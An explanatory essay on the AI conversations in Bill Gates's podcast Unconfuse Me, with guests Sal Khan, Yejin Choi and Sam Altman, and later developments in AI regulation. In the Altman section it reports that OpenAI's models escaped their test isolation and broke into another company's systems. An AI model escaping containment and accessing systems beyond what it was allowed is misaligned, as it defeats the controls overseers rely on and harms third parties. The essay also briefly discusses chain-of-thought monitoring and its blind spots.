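# Bill Gates's podcast Unconfuse Me and its conversations on AI

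## The podcast, its host and its seven episodes

*Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* is an interview podcast in which Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, talks for about half an hour with someone who knows a subject better than he does. His personal website, Gates Notes, published seven episodes between July 2023 and February 2024. The episodes with the computer scientist Yejin Choi and with Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, are mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). AI is also discussed in much of the episode with Sal Khan, founder of the free online learning site Khan Academy, and comes up in the last episode, with the data researcher Hannah Ritchie.

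When Gates and his guests talk about AI, they mostly mean large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. By repeating this, it can write a whole answer, an essay or a lesson plan. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, lets anyone type questions to such a model. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023. While the podcast was running, paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and the free version ran on the older GPT-3.5.

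The conversations also touch on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates defined it slightly differently, by what it could learn rather than what it can already do. He described AGI as software "capable of learning any task or subject" and added that it did not exist yet.

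### Getting unconfused

Gates calls his method "getting unconfused". Early in the second episode, he recalls a librarian at his elementary school and a tennis coach, and says the best way to understand something is to "find somebody who really, deeply understands it", according to the transcript of Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates' *Sal Khan* (2023). Khan also questions Gates about what AI will do to education and work, and some of the episode's most informative passages about AI come from Gates.

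Guests also bring a favourite record. Khan chose Bob Marley's "Redemption Song", one of the first songs he learned on the guitar. The show notes list Jamiroquai's "Virtual Insanity" for Choi and Max Richter's reworking of Vivaldi's *Four Seasons* for Altman.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 July 2023 | Seth Rogen and Lauren Miller Rogen | Alzheimer's disease, marijuana |
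| 2 | 10 August 2023 | Sal Khan | Tutoring, schools and AI |
| 3 | 24 August 2023 | Questlove | Plant-based food |
| 4 | 7 September 2023 | John McWhorter | How languages work and change |
| 5 | 16 November 2023 | Yejin Choi | What LLMs can and cannot do |
| 6 | 11 January 2024 | Sam Altman | The future of AI |
| 7 | 1 February 2024 | Hannah Ritchie | Climate and human progress |

Gates named AI among the podcast's upcoming subjects in his launch announcement, which Slashdot's *Bill Gates Launches New Podcast, Tells Seth Rogen About Smoking Pot* reproduced. The show's general description in podcast apps mentions Alzheimer's, marijuana, plant-based meat and the evolution of language, but not AI. The show notes for the episodes with Questlove, the musician and film-maker, and McWhorter, a linguist at Columbia University, list no AI topic either.

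The first four episodes came out two weeks apart. The Choi episode followed ten weeks later, and Altman's eight weeks after that. In June 2026, the Ritchie episode was still the newest in the feed. On Apple Podcasts, Gates Notes lists the show as active from 2023 to 2024, with eight items made up of the seven conversations and a trailer.

Gates kept talking about AI in public, but in other formats. In the Netflix series *What's Next? The Future with Bill Gates*, released in September 2024, he again talked to guests about technology. More recently he has answered questions instead, as in September 2026, when he warned about AI on The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026).

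### Sal Khan and the AI tutor

Khan was an analyst at a Boston hedge fund in 2004 when he began tutoring a 12-year-old cousin in mathematics after work. Word spread in the family, and he was soon tutoring ten or fifteen cousins. By 2009 almost 100,000 people were using what he had built, and he left finance to run it as a non-profit. Gates said in the episode that it had 140 million users. College Board put the number at more than 190 million in a later interview with Khan.

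Khan Academy is based on the idea that a pupil should master one topic before going on to the next. In an ordinary class, a child who scores 70% on a unit moves on with everyone else and starts the next unit with gaps in their knowledge. Khan told Gates that pupils who use the site for 30 to 60 minutes a week progress 20% or 30% more than expected, and sometimes more. Gates answered "Amazing" and did not ask how the studies had measured this. The method matters because pupils who put in that much time may be the ones who would have done well anyway. Gates himself said that the tools had been a miracle for the most motivated 10% to 15%. Both men saw drawing in the other 85% as an unsolved problem.

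Khan's answer to it is Khanmigo, an AI tutor inside Khan Academy that he had just launched when he spoke to Gates. OpenAI had given him early access to its new model, and he had about 40 of his staff try out uses for it under a non-disclosure agreement. They worried that the model got facts and sums wrong, might introduce bias and was expensive to run, and that pupils would be giving it personal information. The released version has a moderation filter, and parents and teachers can monitor what a child types.

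Khan also explained how his team had made the tutor better at mathematics. At first they asked the model only whether a pupil's answer was right, and the results were poor. Then they told it to write out its own reasoning where the pupil could not see it, and to compare the pupil's answer with that reasoning before replying. The mathematics "improved dramatically", he said. This makes sense because an LLM produces text one piece at a time, so its verdict can draw on written reasoning only if that reasoning comes first.

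Khan hoped Khanmigo would do much more than help with homework. He thought there were moments when it would pass the Turing test, meaning that a person chatting with it would take it for a human. It could tell a bored teenager why algebra mattered, starting from whatever the teenager cared about. He expected that a teacher would soon be able to ask it to split a class of 30 into ten groups and lead the discussion in each. It would also tell the teacher who seemed confused or disengaged, which he thought was about six months away. Within a year or so, he thought, pupils would be quietly asking it questions during a lesson, and it would tell the teacher that three of them had stumbled at the same point.

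Gates mainly expected AI to help with writing. Few pupils get detailed comments on an essay, and he thought AI would be "like a great high school teacher who really marks your essay". He hoped the tools would raise achievement overall within ten years and narrow the gap for low-income and minority students. He was less sure about jobs, which he called the hardest question to answer. However, he saw no danger of having too many teachers, because schools could always shrink their classes.

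Neither man cited a trial of Khanmigo as evidence, and five months earlier Gates had written in his essay that computers had not meaningfully affected any measure of students' achievement. He expected AI to change that within five to ten years. Berger reported in *Bill Gates says A.I. will act like 'a great high school teacher'* (2023) that some teachers already complained that Khanmigo was too quick to help pupils who had not yet tried a problem themselves.

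Gates also talked about the models' oddities, comparing an LLM to "a human that's not very good with context". He said that once it starts telling jokes, it assumes it should keep telling them, and the user almost has to reset it. His favourite example was Sudoku, which the model could not solve. When he pointed out that a solution was wrong, it replied that it must have mistyped. Gates attributed this to the dog-ate-my-homework excuses it had seen humans make.

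### Hannah Ritchie and the question for 2100

Ritchie works at Our World in Data, a research site at the University of Oxford, and came on the show to discuss her book *Not the End of the World*. She and Gates talked about what they would ask a time traveller from the year 2100. Royle reported in *If Bill Gates could ask a time traveler anything* (2024) that Gates wanted to "understand how the AI was either helping them come together" or how people had "dealt with that challenge". He also wanted to know where the energy came from, whether fusion, fission or "some unexpected thing".

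Royle's headline says Gates asked whether AI "doomed or helped humanity". That is stronger than the words she quotes, which describe AI as a challenge that people have somehow dealt with and assume someone is still around to report on it. Ritchie's own question was what share of the world lived on less than $20 a day. She reasoned that if nearly everyone was above that line, climate change could not have ruined farming or health. Gates agreed that quality of life was the right measure.

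Gates returned to the question on the podcast *Possible* in November 2024 and gave a longer answer, listing what he called "four footnotes": AI, nuclear weapons, bioterror weapons and polarization. Benzinga's *Bill Gates Says He'd Would Ask This To A Time Traveler* has the quotation, with AI listed first.

### Gates, Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates is not a neutral host on AI. He ran Microsoft until 2000 and sat on its board until March 2020, and Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft first invested in 2019 because it feared falling behind Google. "We are multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale," Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that year in an email to Gates and Satya Nadella, the chief executive. The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Fortune (2024) reported.

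Gates was sceptical of that deal and warned Nadella, "You're going to burn this billion dollars." Windows Central, in *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI*, attributed his doubts mainly to OpenAI's non-profit structure. By August 2023, the month of the Khan episode, Microsoft's commitment had grown to $13 billion, according to Fin24 (2023). In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, as Fortune reported in February 2026.

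Gates's role in the partnership is less certain. In 2024 *Business Insider*, citing current and former Microsoft executives, reported that he still advised Nadella on AI strategy, reviewed products and helped to recruit senior people. "His opinion is sought every time we make a major change," one executive said, as quoted by Quartz. The same report described him as one of the main forces behind the OpenAI partnership, according to Neowin's *Bill Gates is reportedly still very involved at Microsoft*, which noted that the sources were unnamed. Gates had expected the first billion dollars to be lost, but the two accounts are consistent if he later changed his mind, as he says he did in September 2022.

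Gates told listeners on the show that he and Khan had both had early access to the new models through Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither of them mentioned that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. A listener who did not follow business news could have missed that Gates was praising a product in which his old company had a very large interest. Microsoft had the same interest when Gates interviewed Altman five months later. That interest gave Gates knowledge that few interviewers had, but also a reason to want the technology to succeed.

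### The biology exam

Gates had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. By the middle of 2022 he was impressed but not convinced. He told Khan that he had thought of the model as "kind of an idiot savant", with no practical use. So he challenged OpenAI to get the model to pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit and which is scored from 1 to 5. He would pay no attention until it got a 5. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and he required the model to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained to answer. He expected this to take two or three years, which he planned to spend on HIV and malaria.

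OpenAI returned to Gates within months, when Altman and Greg Brockman, another of its founders, asked in late August to show him something. In early September about thirty people gathered at Gates's house. The model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5. Afterwards the group asked the model a question unrelated to science, which was what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates wrote that its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have managed.

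Gates called the model the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that he first saw in 1980 and that Microsoft based its work on for the next fifteen years. His essay came out on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it he calls the model only "GPT", but Khan, who saw a similar demonstration at about the same time, identified it on the podcast as GPT-4.

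OpenAI had approached Khan because Khan Academy owned a large library of AP biology questions, which OpenAI wanted, he recalled, "to either evaluate or train" the model. Neither man said which it did. Only testing the model on the questions would have been fair practice for the exam, but if OpenAI trained the model on them, it is less clear that Gates's condition was met, and part of the score may reflect preparation for this one exam.

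But coaching would not easily explain everything they saw. Khan asked the model why its answer was right and the other options were wrong, and got an explanation. He asked for ten more questions of the same kind, and the first ones he read were all pretty good. An answer key would not help much with those tasks, or with what to say to the father of a sick child. However, the 5 was for biology, and even the finished GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics and failed at Sudoku. Gates acknowledged such limits on the show, with "lots of footnotes about hallucination", LLMs' tendency to make things up. He said he was still in a state of shock at how good it was, and he thought one had to use the word "understanding" for it.

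## Yejin Choi on common sense and the limits of language models

Gates interviewed Yejin Choi three months after telling Khan that one had to use the word "understanding" for what GPT-4 did. Choi was more careful with the word. She was a professor of computer science at the University of Washington and a senior research manager at the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that Gates's Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle. In 2022 she had won a MacArthur Fellowship for her work on common sense, the unstated everyday knowledge that humans use about how objects and people behave. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview marking her move to Stanford University, she recalled that people in AI used to look down on the subject because it had made so little progress.

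In *The science of AI with Yejin Choi*, Gates (2023) called Choi's April 2023 TED talk "incredibly informative" and said he wanted to know why machines could mimic human thinking more easily than human movement, and whether the race towards larger models was the right approach. His post and the episode notes from Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates list the topics but not her answers, so her views have to come from the talks and interviews she gave before and after the episode.

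### How a language model learns

In *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast interview from July 2024, Choi explained to the mathematician Steven Strogatz how language models are trained. Training starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, in many layers. Engineers feed it text from the internet, and at each point the network gives every possible next word a probability. If the text runs "the clothes dried in the" and the next word is "sun", the software calculates a partial derivative for each weight, which is how much the probability of "sun" would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes "sun" more likely. There are hundreds of billions of weights, and Choi guessed that training one of the best models took a couple of months.

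She added that "correct" is used loosely here. The clothes could just as well have dried in the wind, but training favours only the word that happened to be in the text.

In a second stage, post-training, people give the model's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and its weights are adjusted to favor the kinds of answers they liked. Developers also give the model example answers written by humans. Strogatz had asked ChatGPT whether it understood, and it replied with a careful paragraph denying any subjective understanding. "It sounds like someone coached ChatGPT to say the right thing," Choi said.

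She was just as wary of the model's apologies. In Mindscape's *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*, from 2023, the physicist Sean Carroll told her that ChatGPT had admitted a mistake when he simply repeated his question. Choi replied that people tend to ask "are you sure?" only when they know the answer is wrong, so the model has learned to back off. She suggested asking it after correct answers too, to see whether it still backs off. The model may also have been backing off, without checking its answer, when it said it must have mistyped in the Sudoku example that Gates described to Khan.

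Choi thought ChatGPT behaved in many ways as if it understood, but understood less than its fluent answers suggested. Khan had expected his tutor to pass the Turing test at times, but Choi told Carroll that ChatGPT had not really passed it, partly because it could fail a very simple question in a way no person would.

### Clothes, jugs and a bridge

By the time Choi gave her TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, AI had passed the bar exam, just as GPT-4 had passed Gates's biology exam. She asked the audience whether passing the bar exam meant that AI was also robust at common sense, then showed them three questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

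If five items of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun, how long would 30 items take? GPT-4's answer was 30 hours. The correct answer is five hours, as long as there is room to hang all the clothes, because they dry at the same time. GPT-4 apparently calculated one hour per item and multiplied by 30.

The next question was how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug. The solution is simply to fill the smaller jug. GPT-4's answer was to fill it, pour the water into the larger jug, and then repeat both steps. This would supposedly leave six litres in the smaller jug, but that jug would be empty. The answer looks like a solution to one of a well-known family of puzzles that do require pouring water back and forth.

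The third question was whether cycling across a bridge suspended over nails, screws and broken glass would cause a flat tyre. GPT-4 answered that this was highly likely, which is wrong because the wheels touch only the bridge. Choi presumed that the model could not work out where the sharp objects were relative to the road surface.

Choi explained such failures by comparing common sense to dark matter, which is invisible but affects everything we can see. Text is the visible part of language, and behind it are unspoken rules about how the world works, which people rarely write down because everyone knows them. A model that learns from text will therefore learn that apples are red or green, which many people have written, more reliably than it learns that 30 shirts can dry at once. This is also a reason to be careful with exams like the one that won Gates over, since examiners can assume that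 a human candidate has common sense and so don't test for it.

Three hand-picked questions cannot show how often GPT-4 made such mistakes. Chatbots' answers are also partly random, so another user might have got a better one. The later history of the clothes question is more informative. Choi told Quanta Magazine that the question became popular and the mistake soon seemed to be fixed. She then reordered the clauses, and GPT-4 got it wrong again for a month or two. When that version was fixed too, she asked about a shirt that takes three hours to dry and a pair of trousers that takes five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying.

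A person who knows that clothes dry at the same time can answer all of these versions. Choi concluded that the model's common sense was real but brittle, giving it more credit than she had in her TED talk. She said GPT-4 had acquired "a really impressive amount of common sense" and that she had never seen anything like it in AI. Her claim that the best models made such errors was true in 2023 and still partly true in 2024. Today's leading models answer all three TED questions correctly, but that alone proves little because the questions and answers have been online for years, and a newly invented variant is a fairer test.

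Choi thought common sense also mattered for safety. She used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that tries to make as many paper clips as possible and kills people to use them as material. In The New York Times' *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (2022), she called it naive to think a rule against killing people would solve the problem. At TED, she said the AI might cut down all the trees instead, and nobody could list everything else it should not do. It would need to know these things the way people do. But a model with excellent common sense could know what people want and still pursue the wrong goal.

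### Would a larger model be enough?

Choi also made the broader claim that scale alone, meaning more data, larger networks and more computation during training, would not solve the problem. She called the silly mistakes "an unavoidable side effect of teaching AI through brute-force scale". She argued that language models pick up knowledge as a by-product of predicting words, whereas people learn by trying to make sense of the world. She described giving AI human-like common sense as still a moonshot, and compared relying on scale to trying to reach the Moon by making the tallest building an inch taller at a time.

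Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected on stage that the models' progress had not felt like an inch at a time. Choi agreed that scale had improved performance across the board, but said of scaling, "We don't yet know whether we can fully get there or not", a much weaker claim than "unavoidable". She was again cautious in a seminar at the University of California, Irvine, five days after the Gates episode came out. In the abstract of *Possible Impossibilities and Impossible Possibilities* (Choi, 2023), she said she would ask about the fundamental limits, "if any", of transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

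Progress since then has not settled the matter, because developers changed their methods as well as the size of their models. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make them better at it. Choi (2023) had argued for something similar in the abstract of her keynote *Common Sense*, which called for "inference-time reasoning algorithms", methods that do more of the work when the model answers. She can fairly say that the models improved partly because developers stopped relying on scale alone.

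Those who believe in scale can fairly reply that the new methods start from very large networks and use a great deal of compute themselves, and that the models came to answer her examples correctly without anyone first writing out the rules of everyday life. The optimists' view of how far large models would get was closer to the truth than the moonshot comparison. It is still unknown whether scale alone would have been enough.

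Choi also argued that children learn more efficiently than language models. They do not need to read a trillion words to learn that clothes dry together. Even babies form guesses about the world and test them, while a model does not control what it reads or in what order. Wilkins reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (2026) that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than LLMs. This does not mean that models will hit a ceiling, since an inefficient way of learning can still reach the same result if someone is willing to pay for the data and the computers.

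### Robots and the box of tools

Gates's question about thinking and movement also concerned jobs, since it meant that AI had reached office work before manual work. The episode notes link to an article on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines could do well at things people find hard, such as chess, while struggling with things any small child can do.

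To pick a tool out of a box, the example in the notes, a robot has to tell one tool from the others in an overlapping heap, find a place to grip it and adjust when the heap shifts. People do this without thinking, so they can hardly explain how. The same is true of the clothes question, but the robot's task is also harder to learn because there was no collection of recorded touch and movement comparable to the huge amount of text already online for language models to learn from.

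Choi also saw a problem with robot hardware. She told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that human fingers are "unbelievably dexterous" and that engineers did not yet know how to make such delicate joints. She was sceptical that they would get that far, and doubted it was important to build robots that copied everything a person can do.

Strogatz suggested that AI might need a body to gain common sense, so that it could fall over and play with toys. Choi replied that this would be comforting to believe, but she was not sure, because AI could do "really a lot" with language alone. A robot hand's clumsiness is therefore weak evidence about what a language model can or cannot understand.

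### Small models and the universities

Choi told the TED audience that she worked at a university and a non-profit institute and could not afford the computers needed to train an enormous model. Only a few companies could, which gave them a great deal of power and left other researchers without the means to inspect the models properly. She proposed making models smaller and opening up the data.

A small model can do well if it learns from better material. One method from Choi's team, symbolic knowledge distillation, uses a very large language model to produce much smaller models that specialise in common sense. It also generates common-sense knowledge in a form that people can read and correct. Her lab also wrote down many everyday rules, like the answers adults give to a child's questions, and found that a network trained on them could generalise quickly. In her keynote abstract, she said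 that smaller academic models could "still have an edge" over industry's larger ones if they had such knowledge or better reasoning algorithms.

An obvious weakness of the first method is that somebody has to build the large model first. Choi told Anderson that there might be a "Goldilocks Zone", a right amount of scale beyond which other ideas would matter more.

Her case for openness is stronger, because it does not depend on small models succeeding. Companies keep their post-training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT's modest remarks about its own understanding come from human-written examples or from something the model inferred. They also cannot tell whether a better grasp of drying or a few extra examples about laundry fixed its answer to the clothes question. Her lab published its collection of common-sense knowledge, and she assumed ChatGPT had been trained on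 it. She thought governments should probably be more involved, but worried about rules that would slow research without much benefit.

Choi has kept working on small models at Stanford. In TWIML AI's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026), she discussed using high-quality, diverse data to narrow the gap between small and large models. One of her team's methods generates math problems and filters out the kinds that are already over-represented. Another changes the basic training described above by rewarding the model for "thinking" before it predicts the next word. She also warned that language models give answers that are too similar, which could narrow human creativity and knowledge. This problem could arise even with a model that never made the silly mistakes she criticized in her TED talk.

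In November 2026 Choi and Carlos Guestrin, another Stanford professor, launched Noeri, which helps businesses build specialised AIs from their own data. It raised $110 million from backers including Menlo Ventures and Nvidia, as Dina reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026). In Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, the founders contrast their approach with "a single superintelligence, owned by a few". Choi now has a financial interest in the alternative she argued for in 2023, and the company has put only part of it into practice. Its promise that customers' AIs will "remain entirely yours" would spread ownership more widely but would not give university researchers more access.

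## Sam Altman on AGI, safety and regulation

Gates interviewed Sam Altman in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned to the job within days. The episode, released on 11 January 2024, therefore opened with a short call that Gates had recorded after Altman's return.

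In the Gates Notes transcript, which Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman* reprints in full, Altman calls the period around his dismissal "so crazy" and "a real moment of growing up", and says the team has never felt more productive. Gates replies "Fantastic", then tells listeners that the interview won't cover the dismissal but that they will hear about Altman's commitment to safe and responsible AI. He doesn't ask why the board lost confidence in Altman or what has changed since. This omission matters for the rest of the episode because the non-profit board was responsible for holding the company to its mission, and it had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive.

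### Where a model keeps Shakespeare

Gates first asked how models store what they know. He said engineers can see every number in a network and watch it multiply, but they can't say where its knowledge of Shakespeare is stored. Altman agreed that people understood little so far. He was "a hundred percent" sure their understanding would improve, because researchers can "perfectly x-ray" a network, whereas nobody would slice up a living brain to watch its connections change. Gates was "pretty sure" that people would understand the encoding within five years, by late 2028, and thought this would make training more efficient and the models more accurate.

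Altman said OpenAI had got results before it could explain them. One researcher built GPT-1 largely by himself, without a deep understanding of why it worked. Scaling laws came later. These formulas, based on earlier training runs, predict how much a model will improve with more data and computation. They made OpenAI confident enough to promise Gates a demonstration, apparently the biology exam, before it had trained the model. But scaling laws don't predict how a model will produce its answers.

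Interpretability, the research Gates was asking about, has advanced since then. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found millions of patterns inside one model that matched recognisable concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into almost everything it wrote. In 2025 they traced how a model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. However, their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

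Developers still rely heavily on what models write. Lehane (2026) explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI monitors the "chains of thought" of its Astra model, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This reasoning is much easier to read than the billions of numbers inside the model, but it may leave out what led to the answer. In September 2026 Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Gates's forecast has two years left to run and so far looks too optimistic.

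### "The" and the Riemann hypothesis

Altman told Gates that GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways", which is close to what Choi had said. He also considered it unreliable. If someone asked it the same question 10,000 times, one of the answers would probably be pretty good, but the model could not always identify which.

Gates suggested that GPT-4 reasoned poorly because it produces each new word by sending the text so far through the same layers of multiplication, however easy or hard that word is. Altman said that at a minimum it needed "adaptive compute", meaning more calculation for hard questions than for easy ones. Gates's example of a hard question was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. GPT-4 would use as much compute for each word of its answer to that question as for saying "The".

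The solution was to have models write more words before answering hard questions, which was simpler than designing a new kind of network. Each word takes about the same amount of compute, so writing more words uses more. Khan's team had already done this when they told their tutor to work through a problem out of the pupil's sight. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to do this at length. Such a model might write a few dozen words of reasoning for an easy question and tens of thousands for a hard one. The amount of compute therefore varies with the question, but hardly at all from word to word. Rewarding successful attempts also addresses Altman's other complaint, because it makes the good answer that appeared once in 10,000 attempts more common.

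On 20 November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day. Alpöge still played a large part in finding the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

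The proof has no readable version. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Gates and Altman had expected understanding and ability to grow together, each helping the other, but ability has grown much faster.

### Falling costs and changing jobs

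Altman said OpenAI had cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in a little over three years. That is a halving every seven or eight months. Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts on a chip double about every two years, would give a threefold improvement over the same period. For GPT-3.5, he would "bet" on a reduction by a factor of close to ten. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall almost to zero, and said GPT-4's current price of $20 a month was the highest it would ever be.

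Altman was right that the cost of a given level of ability would fall, but the best models can still be expensive. Adaptive compute makes hard questions cost more to answer, and in December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month plan for people who wanted more access to its strongest reasoning models. Gates brought up cost because he was concerned about fairness, and for poor users the gap between the cheap models and the best ones may matter more than the falling price of the cheap ones.

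Altman said that AI could do tasks but not yet whole jobs, and that it made programmers about three times as fast. He expected agents that would write a complete program and ask a few questions along the way, and perhaps "someday" an AI that could run a company or discover new physics. His prediction about agents came true quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' work was useful.

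The speed of the change from AI scared Altman. He thought society had absorbed earlier changes well because they took a couple of generations, but this one would be "the fastest by far". He still said people would "of course" find new and better jobs. Gates shared the concern about speed but did not ask why those jobs would appear in time, or what should happen to people who lost their old jobs before then.

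### Inspectors for the largest computers

Gates and Altman had both taken part in a session to educate US senators about AI, and Gates recalled senators saying that they "blew it" on social media and should do better this time. When he asked what regulation Altman wanted, Altman said people were "starting to figure that out" and warned that it would be easy to regulate too much. He said countries could differ on copyright and on what models may say, but systems with 100,000 or a million times GPT-4's compute might need a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

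The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* described it as regulating nuclear weapons, which it does not do, and Gates based his objection on the difference between civilian and weapons work. He said nuclear cooperation works on the civilian side because everyone wants to share safety practices, which they don't on the weapons side. If the aim was to stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, he said, "you'd almost want global government", and countries already struggled to cooperate on climate and terrorism. He added that people were citing competition with China as a reason not to slow down, and asked whether any slowdown would be hard to enforce.

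Altman conceded that asking for a slowdown would be "really hard". He proposed instead to let developers do what they wanted unless they used a computing cluster above some extremely high threshold. He guessed there might be five such clusters in the world. Their owners would have to accept the equivalent of weapons inspectors, make their models available for a safety audit, and have them pass tests during training and before deployment. He had talked to heads of state on a world tour that year and found "almost universal support" for the idea.

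Altman's plan is better than a general appeal for caution because very large clusters are expensive and hard to hide, so a small inspectorate could plausibly keep track of five. But it doesn't solve the problem Gates raised. A test matters only if a developer whose model fails has to stop, and a government that thinks it is in a race has the same reason to refuse that as any other slowdown. Altman also didn't say which leaders supported the plan or whether China's was among them, and Gates didn't ask, though he had just brought up China.

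He also didn't ask where the threshold would be, and Altman's two descriptions of it differ widely. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so 100,000 times as much would be 2 × 10³⁰. A million H100s, the leading AI chip when they spoke, running at 40% of their top speed would need more than 150 years to do that many. A rule for such systems would therefore apply to none in 2026, while a rule for the world's five largest clusters would already cover leading AI companies.

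Any limit on training compute also has a weakness that follows from Altman's other remarks in the interview. He expected researchers to get more ability into smaller models, and wanted models to spend more compute when answering. Either change would let a system below the limit become as capable as an earlier one above it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. This measure reflects the result of training, however much compute was used, but it misses what a model gains from reasoning longer or using tools.

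Altman admitted that inspections were "not going to save us from everything". He said much smaller systems would go wrong too, in some cases "probably pretty badly wrong", but he thought the plan would help with "the biggest tier of risks". A later incident supports his admission more than his plan. In July 2026, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges, the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Those models had far less than 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Since the harm happened during testing, a final audit before deployment would have come too late to prevent it.

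### The rules of 2026

No international body inspects AI clusters, and the US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. Illinois's SB 315 is the closest match to Altman's audit. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An annual audit of a company is still very different from a test that each model must pass before release. California's SB 53, already in force, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The systems Altman described to Gates would use 20,000 times that amount.

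*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline to finish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes letting four outside groups examine the company's safety work from a secure environment on its premises. The groups include METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and the interpretability company Goodfire. They are the closest equivalent yet to Altman's inspectors, but OpenAI invited them, whereas the IAEA's inspectors are backed by treaties.

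OpenAI has become much more willing to talk about slowing down. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Altman had told Gates that such a request would be too hard to make. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he again named the IAEA as a model, alongside aviation safety and financial standards. The article added that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre.

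However, OpenAI now asks for less international enforcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company's September 2026 proposal for global standards says they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to adopt them. The regulation Altman described in the interview would have required the largest systems everywhere to pass tests before deployment. OpenAI does want mandatory rules inside the United States, and Lehane wrote that it also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. National laws may be easier to get than a treaty, but they don't answer Gates's objection, because a country that fears falling behind can decline to pass them.

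### Gates's three worries

Near the end, Gates listed his worries about AGI and the even stronger systems he called "AGI+". One was that a "bad guy" would control such a system. He hoped that good people with equally powerful systems would keep this problem small. That depends on defence being about as easy as attack, which it may not be, because a defender has to protect every weak point and an attacker needs only one. OpenAI now describes the advantage that AI gives defenders of computer systems as "potentially temporary".

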